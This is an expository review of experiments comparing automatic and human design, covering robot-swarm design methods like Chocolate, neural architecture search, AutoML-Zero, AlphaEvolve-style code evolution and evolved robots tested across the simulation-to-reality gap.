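The restricted designers had outperformed Vanilla with the same modules, so Francesca and colleagues blamed Vanilla's optimiser. They replaced F-Race with Iterated F-Race and called the new method Chocolate. Iterated F-Race starts with the same kind of elimination, then generates new state machines that resemble the survivors and puts them through another round, repeating this until it has used up its simulations. They changed nothing else and kept the optimiser's default settings.

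The second study reused the five tasks and the programs that Vanilla and the restricted designers had produced, but left out EvoStick and free programming. The researchers ran the old programs on the robots again because the hardware had worn, the robots had new firmware, and the arena had been taken apart and rebuilt.

| Task | First study, real robots | Second study, real robots |
|---|---|---|
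| Shelter | Restricted designers and Vanilla ahead of free programming and EvoStick | Chocolate significantly ahead of restricted designers, who were significantly ahead of Vanilla |
| Network | Restricted designers and EvoStick ahead of Vanilla and free programming | Chocolate and restricted designers level, Vanilla significantly behind |
| Coverage | All four within a few centimetres | All three within two centimetres |
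| Surface and perimeter | EvoStick significantly behind the other three | Chocolate had the best median, with a significant lead over Vanilla |
| Aggregation | Vanilla slightly ahead of both kinds of human design and significantly ahead of EvoStick | Chocolate and Vanilla significantly ahead of restricted designers |

Across the five tasks combined, Chocolate did significantly better than the restricted designers. On individual tasks, its lead was significant only for shelter and aggregation. Francesca and colleagues call Chocolate the first automatic method for robot swarms to outperform a human designer, "at least under specific experimental conditions".

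They also conclude that Chocolate beats human designers whether or not the designers have to use the modules. They infer this from both studies, because Chocolate never competed directly with the free programs. The inference is plausible but depends on results staying the same between the studies, which they did not always do. Vanilla's shelter program crossed the reality gap satisfactorily in the first study, but in the second the same program did noticeably worse on the robots than in simulation.

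### What five designers can establish

Francesca and colleagues acknowledge that five researchers from one laboratory do not represent all experts in swarm robotics. The paper names the five as co-authors to give them credit and make them accountable. Their co-authorship makes it harder to rule out that their expectations influenced the work, although they had expected free programming to win.

Only one person designed for each task under each condition. If the restricted designer for the aggregation task worked less well than usual, for example, all ten runs of the resulting program would repeat the same mistakes. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* nevertheless reuses the ten human programs as examples of manual design.

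The choice of tasks weakens the second study in particular. The researchers saw how Vanilla did on five tasks, worked out what was wrong, and then tested the improved method, Chocolate, on the same five. They changed only a general-purpose optimiser, so they can hardly have tailored Chocolate to a particular task, but new tasks and new human designs would have made a stronger test.

The result is also better evidence about automatic search in general than about evolution. Iterated F-Race has the same cycle of variation and selection as an evolutionary search, but its inventors meant it for tuning the settings of other algorithms, and it eliminates candidates by statistical tests. EvoStick, the only standard evolutionary algorithm in the experiment, did poorly, but it also searched for a different kind of controller, so we can't attribute its poor performance to the algorithm alone.

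Chocolate arranged the modules and set their parameters, as the restricted designers did in their four hours. People still invented the tasks, wrote the scores, built the simulator and wrote the modules. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* points out that modules take effort to write and limit the missions a method can handle. It argues that if somebody has to write a new set for each new mission, the method becomes a form of manual design.

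### Comparisons since 2015

The planned follow-up was a study with many experts from several research groups. The later comparisons described here also come from IRIDIA, but one corrects an important weakness of the 2015 experiment by using several human designs for each task.

Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024), in *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, studied robots that communicate by leaving marks, as ants do with scent trails. Each robot, an e-puck, shines ultraviolet light on a coated floor, which turns magenta and fades back to white in about 50 seconds. Their automatic method, Habanero, builds state machines from modules and uses the same optimiser as Chocolate. They compared it with human designers, an evolved neural network and robots that only wandered. They tested ten programs per method on each of four missions, running each program once in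 simulation and once on real robots, with eight robots per run.

Over the four missions, Habanero did significantly better on the real robots than all the alternatives. In one mission, the robots had to gather anywhere in the arena. Habanero, the human designers and the evolved networks did equally well in simulation, but Habanero did clearly better on the real robots. Its robots marked the floor only occasionally, and the marks became meeting points. The human designs marked the floor continuously, so the real robots got trapped in their own trails and formed separate groups.

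Another mission rewarded robots for gathering in a blue or a green area. Blue earned twice as many points, and the coloured lights went out halfway through. Habanero's robots chose blue and used their marks to stay close to it afterwards. The human-designed swarm also chose blue but could not stay there once the lights were out. On the real robots, the evolved networks did no better than random wandering.

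These results complicate the bias-variance explanation. The human designers built their programs from the same kinds of modules as Habanero, and in the gathering mission their programs scored as well as Habanero's in simulation. Yet their scores dropped more on the real robots. Restricting a design to modules may help it cross the reality gap, but how the modules are combined evidently matters too.

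Evolved networks did better in a comparison run only in simulation. In *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots*, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024) had five "shepherd" robots control ten "sheep" robots. The shepherds had to gather the sheep, scatter them or drive them into marked areas. One kind of sheep approached shepherds that displayed magenta, another fled from shepherds that displayed cyan, and a third did both. The three missions and three kinds of sheep gave nine scenarios.

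Nobody told the designers how the sheep would react, so they had to find out from simulations. Three people with more than a year's experience in swarm robotics built state machines from a fixed set of modules. Two automatic methods were also tested. Pistacchio searched the same set of state machines with Iterated F-Race, and EvoCMY evolved a neural network with 192 weights. Each method could use 100,000 simulations to produce each program.

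Pistacchio and EvoCMY did significantly better than the human designers and about as well as each other. Both produced shepherds that used the colour signals, which worked at up to 40 centimetres. For example, the shepherds led sheep attracted to magenta from the front by displaying magenta while moving away from the sheep's yellow lights. The human designers rarely used colour, and their shepherds mostly pushed the sheep by getting within 3 centimetres of them. Garzón Ramos and Birattari conclude that the search explored the possibilities more effectively than people did.

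This is the clearest case here of a standard evolutionary algorithm beating human designers, but two features of the experiment favoured the algorithm. The experiment used no real robots, on which evolved networks had failed in the other comparisons. The sheep's behaviour was also deliberately kept secret, whereas an engineer on an ordinary project would ask how the sheep work or test them one at a time. The human result again rests on a single program per scenario, compared with ten for each automatic method.

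Advanced Science News' *Autonomous robot swarms come together to perform a variety of missions* (2024) describes Mandarina, a method that automatically designed software for 15 missions, each a series of tasks for twenty e-pucks to perform in sequence. Mandarina outperformed all the baseline methods in the study. Garzón Ramos told the outlet that automatic design can produce the software "without requiring an expert designer", but outperforming baseline methods does not by itself show how an expert would have done.

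### Software written by language models

Large language models can also produce a swarm's software without a human programmer. They write a program from a description of the task, drawing on the human-written code in their training data. They therefore bring in many human assumptions, which the roboticists of the 1990s wanted to avoid.

*LLM2Swarm* (2024) connected simulated robots to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The model can write a controller before the swarm is deployed or during a quiet phase afterwards. According to the paper, this should speed up development and let non-experts specify what robots should do, but giving a swarm new software during deployment makes it harder to control as well as more autonomous.

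*Online automatic code generation for robot swarms* (2025) goes further, with a mixed swarm of flying and ground robots that starts without any code for avoiding obstacles. When the robot in charge stops making progress, it sends a request to the language model DeepSeek R1, extracts the program from the reply and passes it to the other robots. If the swarm gets stuck again, the robot can describe what happened and ask for an improvement. This is on-line design because the swarm requests and runs the code automatically.

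Both papers demonstrate that the approach can work, but not that it works better than a human designer. Testing that would require giving people and a language model the same new tasks, the same time and the same robots, as Francesca and colleagues did for their methods.

### Human designs as a starting point

People and evolutionary search can also work on the same design. *EvoRobogami* (Huang, Howard and colleagues, 2022) examined what happens when an evolving population starts with human designs in it. Thirteen students with some experience in robot design created robots with two to six legs. They could change the shapes and sizes of the parts, but a fixed rule determined how the legs moved. Each robot had 30 simulated seconds to walk as far forward as it could, and lost half a point for every unit it strayed sideways.

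The three terrains were flat ground, a surface with regular bumps, and a valley with one vertical wall and one sloping wall. The students could revise each design up to ten times. Huang and colleagues set this limit so that the designs would reflect the students' intuition rather than extended trial and error.

The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, sorts robots into a grid of 400 cells by body length and the unevenness of the legs. It keeps the best robot in each cell, which produces a collection of different designs. Huang and colleagues started the search with 30 robots, of which 0, 5, 15, 25 or all 30 were the students' best designs and the rest were random. Each version ran ten times and evaluated about 60,000 new robots per run.

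| Terrain | Average score of the human designs | Final average, starting with no human designs | Final average, starting with 25 human designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 7.40 | 6.50 | 8.09 |
| Bumps | 5.99 | 5.79 | 6.25 |
| Valley | 1.24 | 6.52 | 5.83 |

The students' designs improved the result of the search on flat ground and on bumps. On flat ground, the search with 25 human designs also needed only about 1,480 of its 2,000 rounds to match the best tenth of the robots that evolution had produced without help. The table does not show that students beat evolution on flat ground, because the final averages cover all 400 cells, including body shapes that no sensible designer would choose.

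In the valley, the human designs made the result worse. The valley's uneven walls call for an asymmetrical robot, but the students mostly designed symmetrical ones. Their designs directed the search to an unpromising region, and the search had not fully recovered by the end. Huang and colleagues conclude at one point that human input helps in all cases, but their figures for the valley contradict this. Their more cautious conclusion, that human input helps when people understand the problem, fits the data.

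On flat ground, starting with 25 human and five random designs also led to a higher final average than starting with 30 human designs. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the mixed population. By the end, evolved descendants had replaced all the original human designs.

These findings do not support a general rule for or against building human assumptions into the search. Knowledge of a problem can save a lot of searching, but somebody has to judge whether people know enough. That would have been hard to judge in advance for the valley, although the students' low scores were a warning. All the experiments used simulations of one kind of robot.

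### The human work that papers leave out

The comparisons from IRIDIA follow the manifesto's ban on adjusting a method for a particular task. Most research on evolved swarms does not, and Birattari and colleagues complain that its papers often leave out the adjustments. In that research, an evolved design that looks better than a human one may owe much of its quality to the person who kept revising how designs were scored.

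Such a process is also difficult to repeat. A computer can run the same search twenty times from different random starts, but a person who has revised a score until it works cannot forget what they learned and begin again. Birattari and colleagues say that researchers therefore carry out the whole process only once, and nobody finds out how reliably it works or whether another person would succeed with it.

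Common testing practices add to the problem. *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, a 2016 review by Francesca and Birattari, describes several studies that ran a search twenty times and tried only the best result on real robots. Many others used only simulation. When researchers did use robots, they often gave an isolated demonstration with too few runs for a statistical comparison. Studies that proposed a new method usually did not compare it with existing ones.

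According to the manifesto, researchers should name each method, publish its code and all its settings, and test it unchanged on several missions. EvoStick, Vanilla and Chocolate have names for this reason, and nobody adjusted them for a particular task. But people did intervene between the two 2015 studies, when they looked at Vanilla's results and replaced its optimiser. Francesca and colleagues report that step openly. A full count of the human work behind Chocolate would have to include it and the time spent writing the twelve modules before the four-hour period began.

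## Experiments that measure how much the human-built search space contributes

A design's score reflects both the search that found it and the choices of the people who defined the set of designs the search could reach. Researchers can test how much each contributed in two ways. They can keep the search space fixed and replace the search with something much weaker, such as picking designs at random. If the results barely change, most of the performance came from the search space. Or they can remove human-made parts from the space and measure how much of the lost performance the search recovers.

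Most experiments of this kind come from machine learning, where the designs are programs and a computer can build and test thousands of them using few resources.

### Random choice in a hand-built space

Neural architecture search automatically chooses a neural network's layers and connections. By 2019, researchers had tried evolution, reinforcement learning and gradient-based methods for this. To save computing time, they usually searched only for a small block, called a cell, and repeated it according to a hand-written plan to form the whole network.

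Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested how much the elaborate searches added. They used the search space of DARTS, a leading gradient-based method. Its cell for language modelling has eight nodes. Each node takes its input from one earlier point in the cell and applies one of four simple functions, which allows about 2.6 billion cells. Li and Talwalkar made all these choices at random and never modified the resulting cells. In each of four trials, they scored 2,000 random cells quickly, using one set of weights that all the cells shared, and trained the best one from scratch. They then fully trained the best cell from the four trials.

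On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, the random method reached a perplexity of 55.5, compared with a published 55.7 for DARTS. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the random method had an average error rate of 2.85%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS. The random method's small lead on text means little, because a second run with different random numbers scored 56.5, worse than DARTS. Li and Talwalkar had also tried several settings for the random method before the final test.

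Earlier papers made the elaborate searches look better by comparing them with very few random designs. On the text task, one paper used a single random cell and another used eight. The best network for that task in Li and Talwalkar's comparison, with a perplexity of 54.4, was designed by hand, although it used an extra technique that would probably have improved the networks found by search too.

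Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the test to eight search methods and five sets of images. For each method and image set, they trained eight networks found by the search and eight drawn at random from the same space, all in the same way. They then computed the relative improvement

RI = 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r

where Acc_m is the average accuracy of the searched networks and Acc_r that of the random ones. If the random networks classify 97.0% of images correctly and the searched ones 97.3%, RI is about 0.3.

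The 40 results ranged from −3.44 to 2.87, and in 13 of them the searched networks did worse than the random ones. Only PDARTS outperformed the random networks on all five image sets. NSGANET, the one evolutionary method among the eight, outperformed them on four, by up to 2.00.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much other choices affected accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| What changed | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
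|---|---|
| Searched networks instead of random ones, for the best of the eight methods | 0.69 |
| All the training tricks from recent papers instead of basic training | More than 3 |
| A deliberately worse set of operations in the cell | 0.18 |
| Different random numbers during training | 0.13 on average |

People had chosen the training tricks and designed the general structure of the cell. Yang and colleagues think this structure is probably why even poor operations worked well.

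These results show how good the spaces were, but they are a poor test of search. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space, and their image classification accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. Experts had already removed almost all the bad designs, so even a perfect search could have gained very little.

### Evolving a learning algorithm from basic mathematics

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried the opposite approach, removing most of the human-made parts to try to evolve a complete learning algorithm from basic mathematical operations. Each candidate is a program with three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict turns an input into a prediction, and Learn adjusts the memory after seeing the correct answer. All three start empty, and the search fills them from a list of 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, such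 as multiplying a vector by a number. The list excludes derivatives and everything specific to machine learning.

In each cycle, the search removes the oldest program from the population, picks ten programs at random and copies the best of them, usually with a mutation. A mutation can insert or delete an instruction, replace a whole function with random instructions, or change one detail, such as where an instruction stores its result.

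Good programs are rare in this space. Real and colleagues found that, on the easy task of fitting a straight-line relationship, about one in ten million random programs beat a standard hand-designed method. With the same number of trials, evolution succeeded five times as often as random search. Its advantage grew as the tasks got harder, and on nonlinear data random search found no successful programs.

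However, these measurements used a search space that had been narrowed by hand. It included only the operations that a known solution needs, and the length of each function was fixed to match that solution. Without this help, random search would have failed even on the easy task. The paper's most striking result, in which evolution rediscovered a two-layer neural network together with backpropagation, the standard way to train one, also came from a narrowed space. That space was limited to the operations such networks need, and a network of the same type had generated the data, so a good solution of that form was certain to exist.

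The main experiment dropped these restrictions. The programs had to tell two classes of CIFAR-10 images apart, and the search ran on 10,000 processes at once. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved algorithm beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes it had not seen during the search. After tuning, the best algorithm classified 84.06% of full-size test images correctly, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a simpler linear method. It was also ahead on three other image sets. The evolved code contained several techniques that researchers already knew, such as predicting with the sum of the weights from all training steps.

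The AutoML-Zero search recovered a good deal without ready-made parts, but it remained far behind the hand-built spaces. A random network from the DARTS space gets about 97% on CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, which is harder than distinguishing two classes. The DARTS networks rely on convolution, an operation that scans the whole image with the same small filter, and the AutoML-Zero space can't express it.

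Real and colleagues acknowledge that their own choices still biased the search space. For example, they fed the programs one image at a time, which rules out techniques that work on batches. Some lines of evolved code also happened to produce a good value for a setting on the tasks used in the search but would not have done so on others. After the search, people had to spend a lot of time recognising these lines and replacing them with an adjustable constant.

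### How AlphaEvolve works

AutoML-Zero mutates programs blindly. In code evolution, a large language model proposes the changes. The best-known system is AlphaEvolve from Google DeepMind, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe. It works as follows:

1. A person writes a starting program and marks the blocks of code that may change. The program has to be complete, but it can be very crude.
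2. A person also writes the evaluator, a piece of code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. It can begin with easy tests and give harder ones only to the programs that pass.
3. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from its archive, along with a few others as inspiration. It puts them in a prompt with their scores, instructions and any background the user wants to add, such as equations or research papers.
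4. A language model replies with changes, written as passages of code to find and their replacements. The 2025 version used two models, a fast one for many suggestions and a more capable one for occasional better ones.
5. AlphaEvolve applies the changes, scores the new program and adds promising ones to the archive, which keeps varied programs as well as good ones. Then it returns to step 3.

The most famous result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, which takes 48 multiplications of individual numbers. Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. The people running AlphaEvolve chose to evolve a program that searches for such methods, rather than the method itself, and they started from a standard optimisation algorithm. AlphaEvolve produced the improved program through 15 mutations.

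Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them. For some of the matrix problems, the researchers got better results when they put their own ideas into the starting program.

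Other accounts describe considerable human preparation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a larger study of AlphaEvolve in mathematics, says that the user typically provides the evaluator. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns computing on encrypted data, a programmer begins by supplying expert-guided instructions, a code example and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions.

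### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve matter by switching them off one at a time, a procedure called ablation. In the "no evolution" version, the language model received the same starting program every time instead of its earlier improvements. Another version left the background information out of the prompt. They ran both versions on the matrix problem and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

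Three more versions were tested on the matrix problem alone. One used only a small language model, one could change only a single function of the program, and one could not revise its own prompts. All five versions did worse than the full system.

This is the best evidence that AlphaEvolve's evolutionary loop contributes something, but it covers only two problems, with three runs per version. It also doesn't show whether the loop has to be so elaborate, because no version replaced it with a simple loop that still gave the model earlier programs.

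### Code evolution against repeated sampling

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this with two simple methods. In repeated sampling, the language model generates many programs independently, and the best is kept. Sequential sampling works in generations. After the first, each prompt also contains three programs chosen at random from those in the previous generation that ran without errors. Scores don't affect which programs are chosen, so there is variation but no selection until the end.

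AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so Gideoni and colleagues compared the two methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. Robert Lange, one of ShinkaEvolve's developers, helped with the runs. All three methods used models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, the same basic prompts and a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. The table shows five of the problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget.

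| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a unit square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn problem: spread 11 points so that no three form a very small triangle (higher is better) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
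| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem because of the cost, so a few of these results could change with a repeat. Simple methods were clearly not enough for the kissing number problem, where none of the three methods came near AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues had found that evolution helps on this problem and one other.

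Gideoni and colleagues then changed the search space. The goal in the uncertainty inequality problem is to find a function that makes a certain quantity as small as possible. In the usual formulation, the function is a sum of four terms with adjustable coefficients. AlphaEvolve had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the new study reached the same figure. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow eight terms and rescaled them to make the calculation more stable. All three methods then reached 0.3482. Changing the formulation by hand therefore improved the value by about twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

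ShinkaEvolve's results also depended on its prompt. The standard prompt for packing circles contains expert hints, such as placing circles at the corners. The system found its best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that gave minimal information. The same hints made the two simple methods slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that someone wrote the hints after seeing the mistakes ShinkaEvolve tended to make. If so, the hints are a product of the semi-automatic design that Birattari and colleagues wanted researchers to report.

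The two simple methods, repeated sampling and sequential sampling, also both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult optimisation problems from programming contests. In ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six, while repeated sampling beat it on only two. Both methods first needed an extra step in which the model corrected its own errors. Feedback helps on some tasks, even if scoring and selection add little.

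Some evidence suggests that the design of the evolutionary loop does affect results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open-source system, which outperformed ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems under matched conditions. But this comparison was between elaborate systems, so it doesn't show that any of them would beat repeated sampling.

### What the language model changes

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs, each of 100 rounds, from four code-evolution systems and had a language model sort every change into one or more of nine types. The model's labels agreed well with a human's on a sample of 200 changes.

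The most common type of change was adjusting numerical constants. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The final program was typically only six changes away from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on contest problems. Such short chains leave little room for improvements to build on one another, which may be why sampling does so well. AlphaEvolve's chain of 15 mutations on the matrix problem was unusually long by comparison.

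Pelleriti and colleagues also rescored the contest programs on hidden tests. Two of the four systems had produced programs that overfit the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. Gideoni and colleagues used only the public tests for their contest comparison, so the simple methods' lead in that comparison might not hold on hidden tests.

### Whether a language model removes human judgement

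People who build an ordinary search space decide which parts and mutations to allow. Novikov and colleagues point out that a language model makes hand-written mutations unnecessary because it can draw on its general knowledge. Nobody told AlphaEvolve which changes to try on the matrix problem. On this reading, the model makes a decision that people used to make. Its knowledge comes from human writing, but so does much of what an engineer knows, and we still credit the engineer with the design. The model also needs training only once and can then work on many problems, much like the automatic methods in the 2019 manifesto.

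On the other reading, the language model reintroduces human judgement. The evolved matrix program replaced Adam, a standard optimiser, with a well-known variant and added commonly used kinds of noise and penalties. An example prompt in the *AlphaEvolve* paper includes a request for an idea "inspired by your expert knowledge of optimization and machine learning". AutoML-Zero had to find such techniques starting from arithmetic, whereas they already appear in a language model's training data. The search space nominally includes all possible programs, but the model mostly proposes the kinds that people write. This bias is harder to examine than a list of twelve modules or 65 operations because nobody has written it down.

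On both readings, the model already contains a great deal of knowledge. They differ on whether the search gets beyond that knowledge, which experiments could help settle. The first reading would be favoured if code evolution, given a minimal prompt and a crude starting program, kept improving long after repeated sampling from the same model had stopped producing better results. AlphaEvolve's ablations give some support for this on two problems. The results of Gideoni and colleagues are mostly evidence against it, at least for budgets of $20.

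The second reading would gain support if a model trained without a field's literature did much worse on that field's problems, even with a long search. None of these studies tested this. AlphaEvolve did worse with only a small language model, but small models differ from large ones in reasoning ability as well as knowledge.

A third experiment would test whether a language model can make the kind of decision that, when made by humans, made the largest difference to the uncertainty inequality. Gideoni and colleagues allowed more terms in the function, which no system they tested could have done because the formulation was part of the evaluator. Researchers could let a language model rewrite the formulation and have a separate program check that any answer still solves the original problem. If the model regularly found better formulations without hints, it would be doing a large part of the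 work that people still do to build the search space.

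## Evolved robots that were built and tested

Unlike an evolved program, which runs on the same kind of computer during and after the search, an evolved robot usually has to cross the reality gap, the difference between its simulator and the real world. Building the robot therefore tests the choices people made before the search began, especially the simulator and how designs were scored.

Most evolutionary roboticists have evolved only a controller, for a body that people had already designed. *Evolving embodied intelligence from materials to machines* (Howard, Eiben and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to a lack of versatile and affordable ways to manufacture new bodies. Sims had evolved creatures' bodies as well as their controllers in 1994, but only in simulation.

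### Printed bodies

The first 3D-printed evolved robots came from Brandeis University. In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) evolved bodies and controllers together, an approach called co-design. Pollack had earlier evolved Lego structures, but people had to assemble them by hand. He and Lipson wanted to automate the manufacturing as well.

Lipson and Pollack's robots consist of bars, linear actuators and artificial neurons. The bars meet at ball joints, the actuators make bars longer or shorter, and the neurons control the actuators. The robots have no sensors, so they can't react to their surroundings. Lipson and Pollack chose such elementary parts because they thought using simpler parts would build fewer assumptions into the design. In theory, they say, the ideal building blocks would be atoms.

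Four lists described each robot. They contained points in space, bars (each with two end points, a length and a stiffness), neurons with the strengths of their connections, and pairings of neurons with the bars they moved. The search began with 200 empty robots. Mutations could change a bar's length, add or remove a bar or neuron, split a bar in two, or attach a neuron to a bar. A robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved during twelve cycles of its neural network.

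No robot moved for the first few dozen generations. Movement requires at least a neural network with a changing output and a bar connected to it, so every robot scored zero until chance put these parts together. A run took 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 evaluations.

The simulator treated motion as a series of still positions, each of which had to be stable. This ruled out jumping, but Lipson and Pollack expected slow, stable movements to transfer more reliably to real robots. A program then turned the points and lines of the chosen robots into solid parts, using ready-made models of a bar, a joint and an actuator. A commercial printer produced each body in one piece, joints included, in 12 to 22 hours, and people snapped in the motors.

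| Robot | Distance in simulation | Distance on a real floor, adjusted for the smaller size of the printed robot | Real distance as a share of simulated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm | Almost 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm | 27% |

Lipson and Pollack write that the three machines "faithfully reproduced" the behaviour of their virtual ancestors, which is true of how they moved. The pusher, for example, pressed an actuator against the floor and ratcheted itself forward, as it had in simulation. But two of the three covered much less ground than predicted because their limbs slipped. As a result, the tetrahedron travelled the farthest on the floor, although it had travelled the least in simulation.

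According to the paper, people only fitted the motors and specified in the simulation the "universe" of things that could be manufactured. But the second task includes two of the seven decisions, the representation and the simulator. Lipson and Pollack also set the problem and the score, tried several rules for selecting parents and replacing robots, and chose which of the best designs to print. They didn't have to accept a design for use, since nobody was going to rely on these robots.

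The search determined how many bars a robot had, how they fitted together and how the robot moved. It also produced symmetry, although the score did not reward it. The arrow, for example, has two matching side limbs that push while its centre retracts. Lipson and Pollack suggest that symmetrical robots are more likely to travel in a straight line and so get further. In Bentley's work, four-legged tables appeared only after the researchers had imposed symmetry, so the arrow is better evidence that a search can find symmetry unaided.

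Other researchers have limited the available parts to keep evolved robots buildable. Lund evolved bodies made of Lego parts, which restricted the range of possible designs (Alattas, Patel and Sobh, 2017, *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems*). Faíña and colleagues proposed ready-made robot modules for the same reason. Both approaches put human knowledge about manufacturing into the representation.

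### How a search exploits errors in the simulator

The slipping limbs are an example of a general problem. Let *r* be the distance a robot would really cover and *e* the error of the simulator for that robot. The search sees only the simulated distance *s*:

s = r + e

A robot can get a high *s* because it is good or because the simulator overestimates its performance. Suppose the simulator is accurate for 99 gaits out of 100, and the best of these covers 60 centimetres. The remaining gait would really cover only 20 centimetres, but its feet grip the simulated floor too well, so it scores 80 and the search picks it. The more designs a search tries, the more likely it is to come across such an error.

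According to *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013), most engineers sense intuitively where their simulation tools are wrong and avoid relying on them there, whereas nothing steers an ordinary search away from such errors. The fitness function usually leaves out this part of engineering judgement.

Mouret and colleagues measured the gap between simulated and real performance on a four-legged robot with eight motors. The legs swung in a fixed rhythm, and the search could set only two numbers, the angle around which the legs swung and how far they swung. The score was the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation and 411 on the real robot. The real results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 425 millimetres compared with 55 in simulation.

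Since the gait depended on only two numbers, the researchers could map nearly all the possibilities. They tested 5,500 gaits in simulation and 5,500 on the real robot. The simulated map had four regions of good gaits, while the real one had only one important region. Some of the gaits that scored highest in simulation hardly worked on the real robot. Mouret and colleagues blame the simulator's treatment of slipping feet and of gaits that often leave the robot off balance, when small errors have large effects.

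But the two maps also overlapped. Many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both simulation and reality, which is about as good as a gait tuned by hand. The search could therefore find a useful gait in simulation, provided it stayed in the region where the simulator was accurate.

### Why not evolve on the real robot

Researchers can avoid the reality gap by scoring every candidate on real hardware, but this is slow. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) reports that the corridor experiment with the Khepera robot took 65 hours for 100 generations. The robot also needs a constant power supply and a way to return to its starting point, and random controllers tend to damage it.

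Evolving on real hardware does not guarantee a robust design either. In the Sussex experiment with the paper triangle, evolution on the real robot took about 36 hours. The resulting controllers were correct about 80% of the time, and only under certain lighting. They failed if somebody opened the blinds during the day, because they had evolved in one laboratory with one kind of light and had come to depend on it.

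Another approach is to improve the simulator. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* lists the early advice, which was to base the simulator on measurements of the real robot, add noise to the simulated sensors and motors, and calibrate it with tests on the robot. Critics of evolutionary robotics objected that an accurate simulator of a complicated robot might take longer to build than evolution would save, or run too slowly to be useful.

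### Jakobi's minimal simulations

Jakobi, who worked at Sussex, took the opposite approach and made the simulator as simple as possible. He argued that a simulator has to be accurate only about the things a controller uses. His method works as follows:

1. An engineer lists the interactions between the robot and its surroundings that are sufficient for the task, and models them roughly. Jakobi calls these the base set.
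2. A simulator also needs values for many things outside the base set. The engineer varies these at random from one trial to the next. A controller that depends on any of them will succeed in some trials and fail in others, which lowers its average score.
3. The engineer also varies the base set slightly between trials, so that a controller has to tolerate small errors in the model.

It matters that the variation occurs between trials. In an earlier experiment, Jakobi and his colleagues had added the same high level of noise to every trial. Some controllers evolved to use the noise and failed on the real robot, which had less of it.

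Jakobi tested the method with a Khepera in a T-shaped maze. A light shone on the robot from the left or right as it drove up the first corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn towards that side. The simulator represented the maze as two separate corridors. It moved the robot along the first, then lifted it out, turned it through 90 degrees and put it in the middle of the second. The whole program was about 300 lines long and used two small tables of numbers.

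The main error in this model was behind the robot, where the simulator had a solid wall instead of the opening the robot would have come through at a real junction. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that part of the wall unreliable, so that they were high in some trials and low or completely random in others. He also varied the length of the first corridor from 40 to 60 centimetres, the width of both corridors from 13 to 23 centimetres, the robot's starting angle, and the length of the lit section.

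Good controllers evolved within about 1,000 generations, which took about four hours on a workstation. The same number of trials on a real robot would have taken 17 months. Jakobi loaded a typical controller onto a Khepera robot and ran it 60 times in corridors of three different widths. It turned the right way every time, even in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulator. All 60 runs used the same controller, so they are stronger evidence for that controller's reliability than for the method's.

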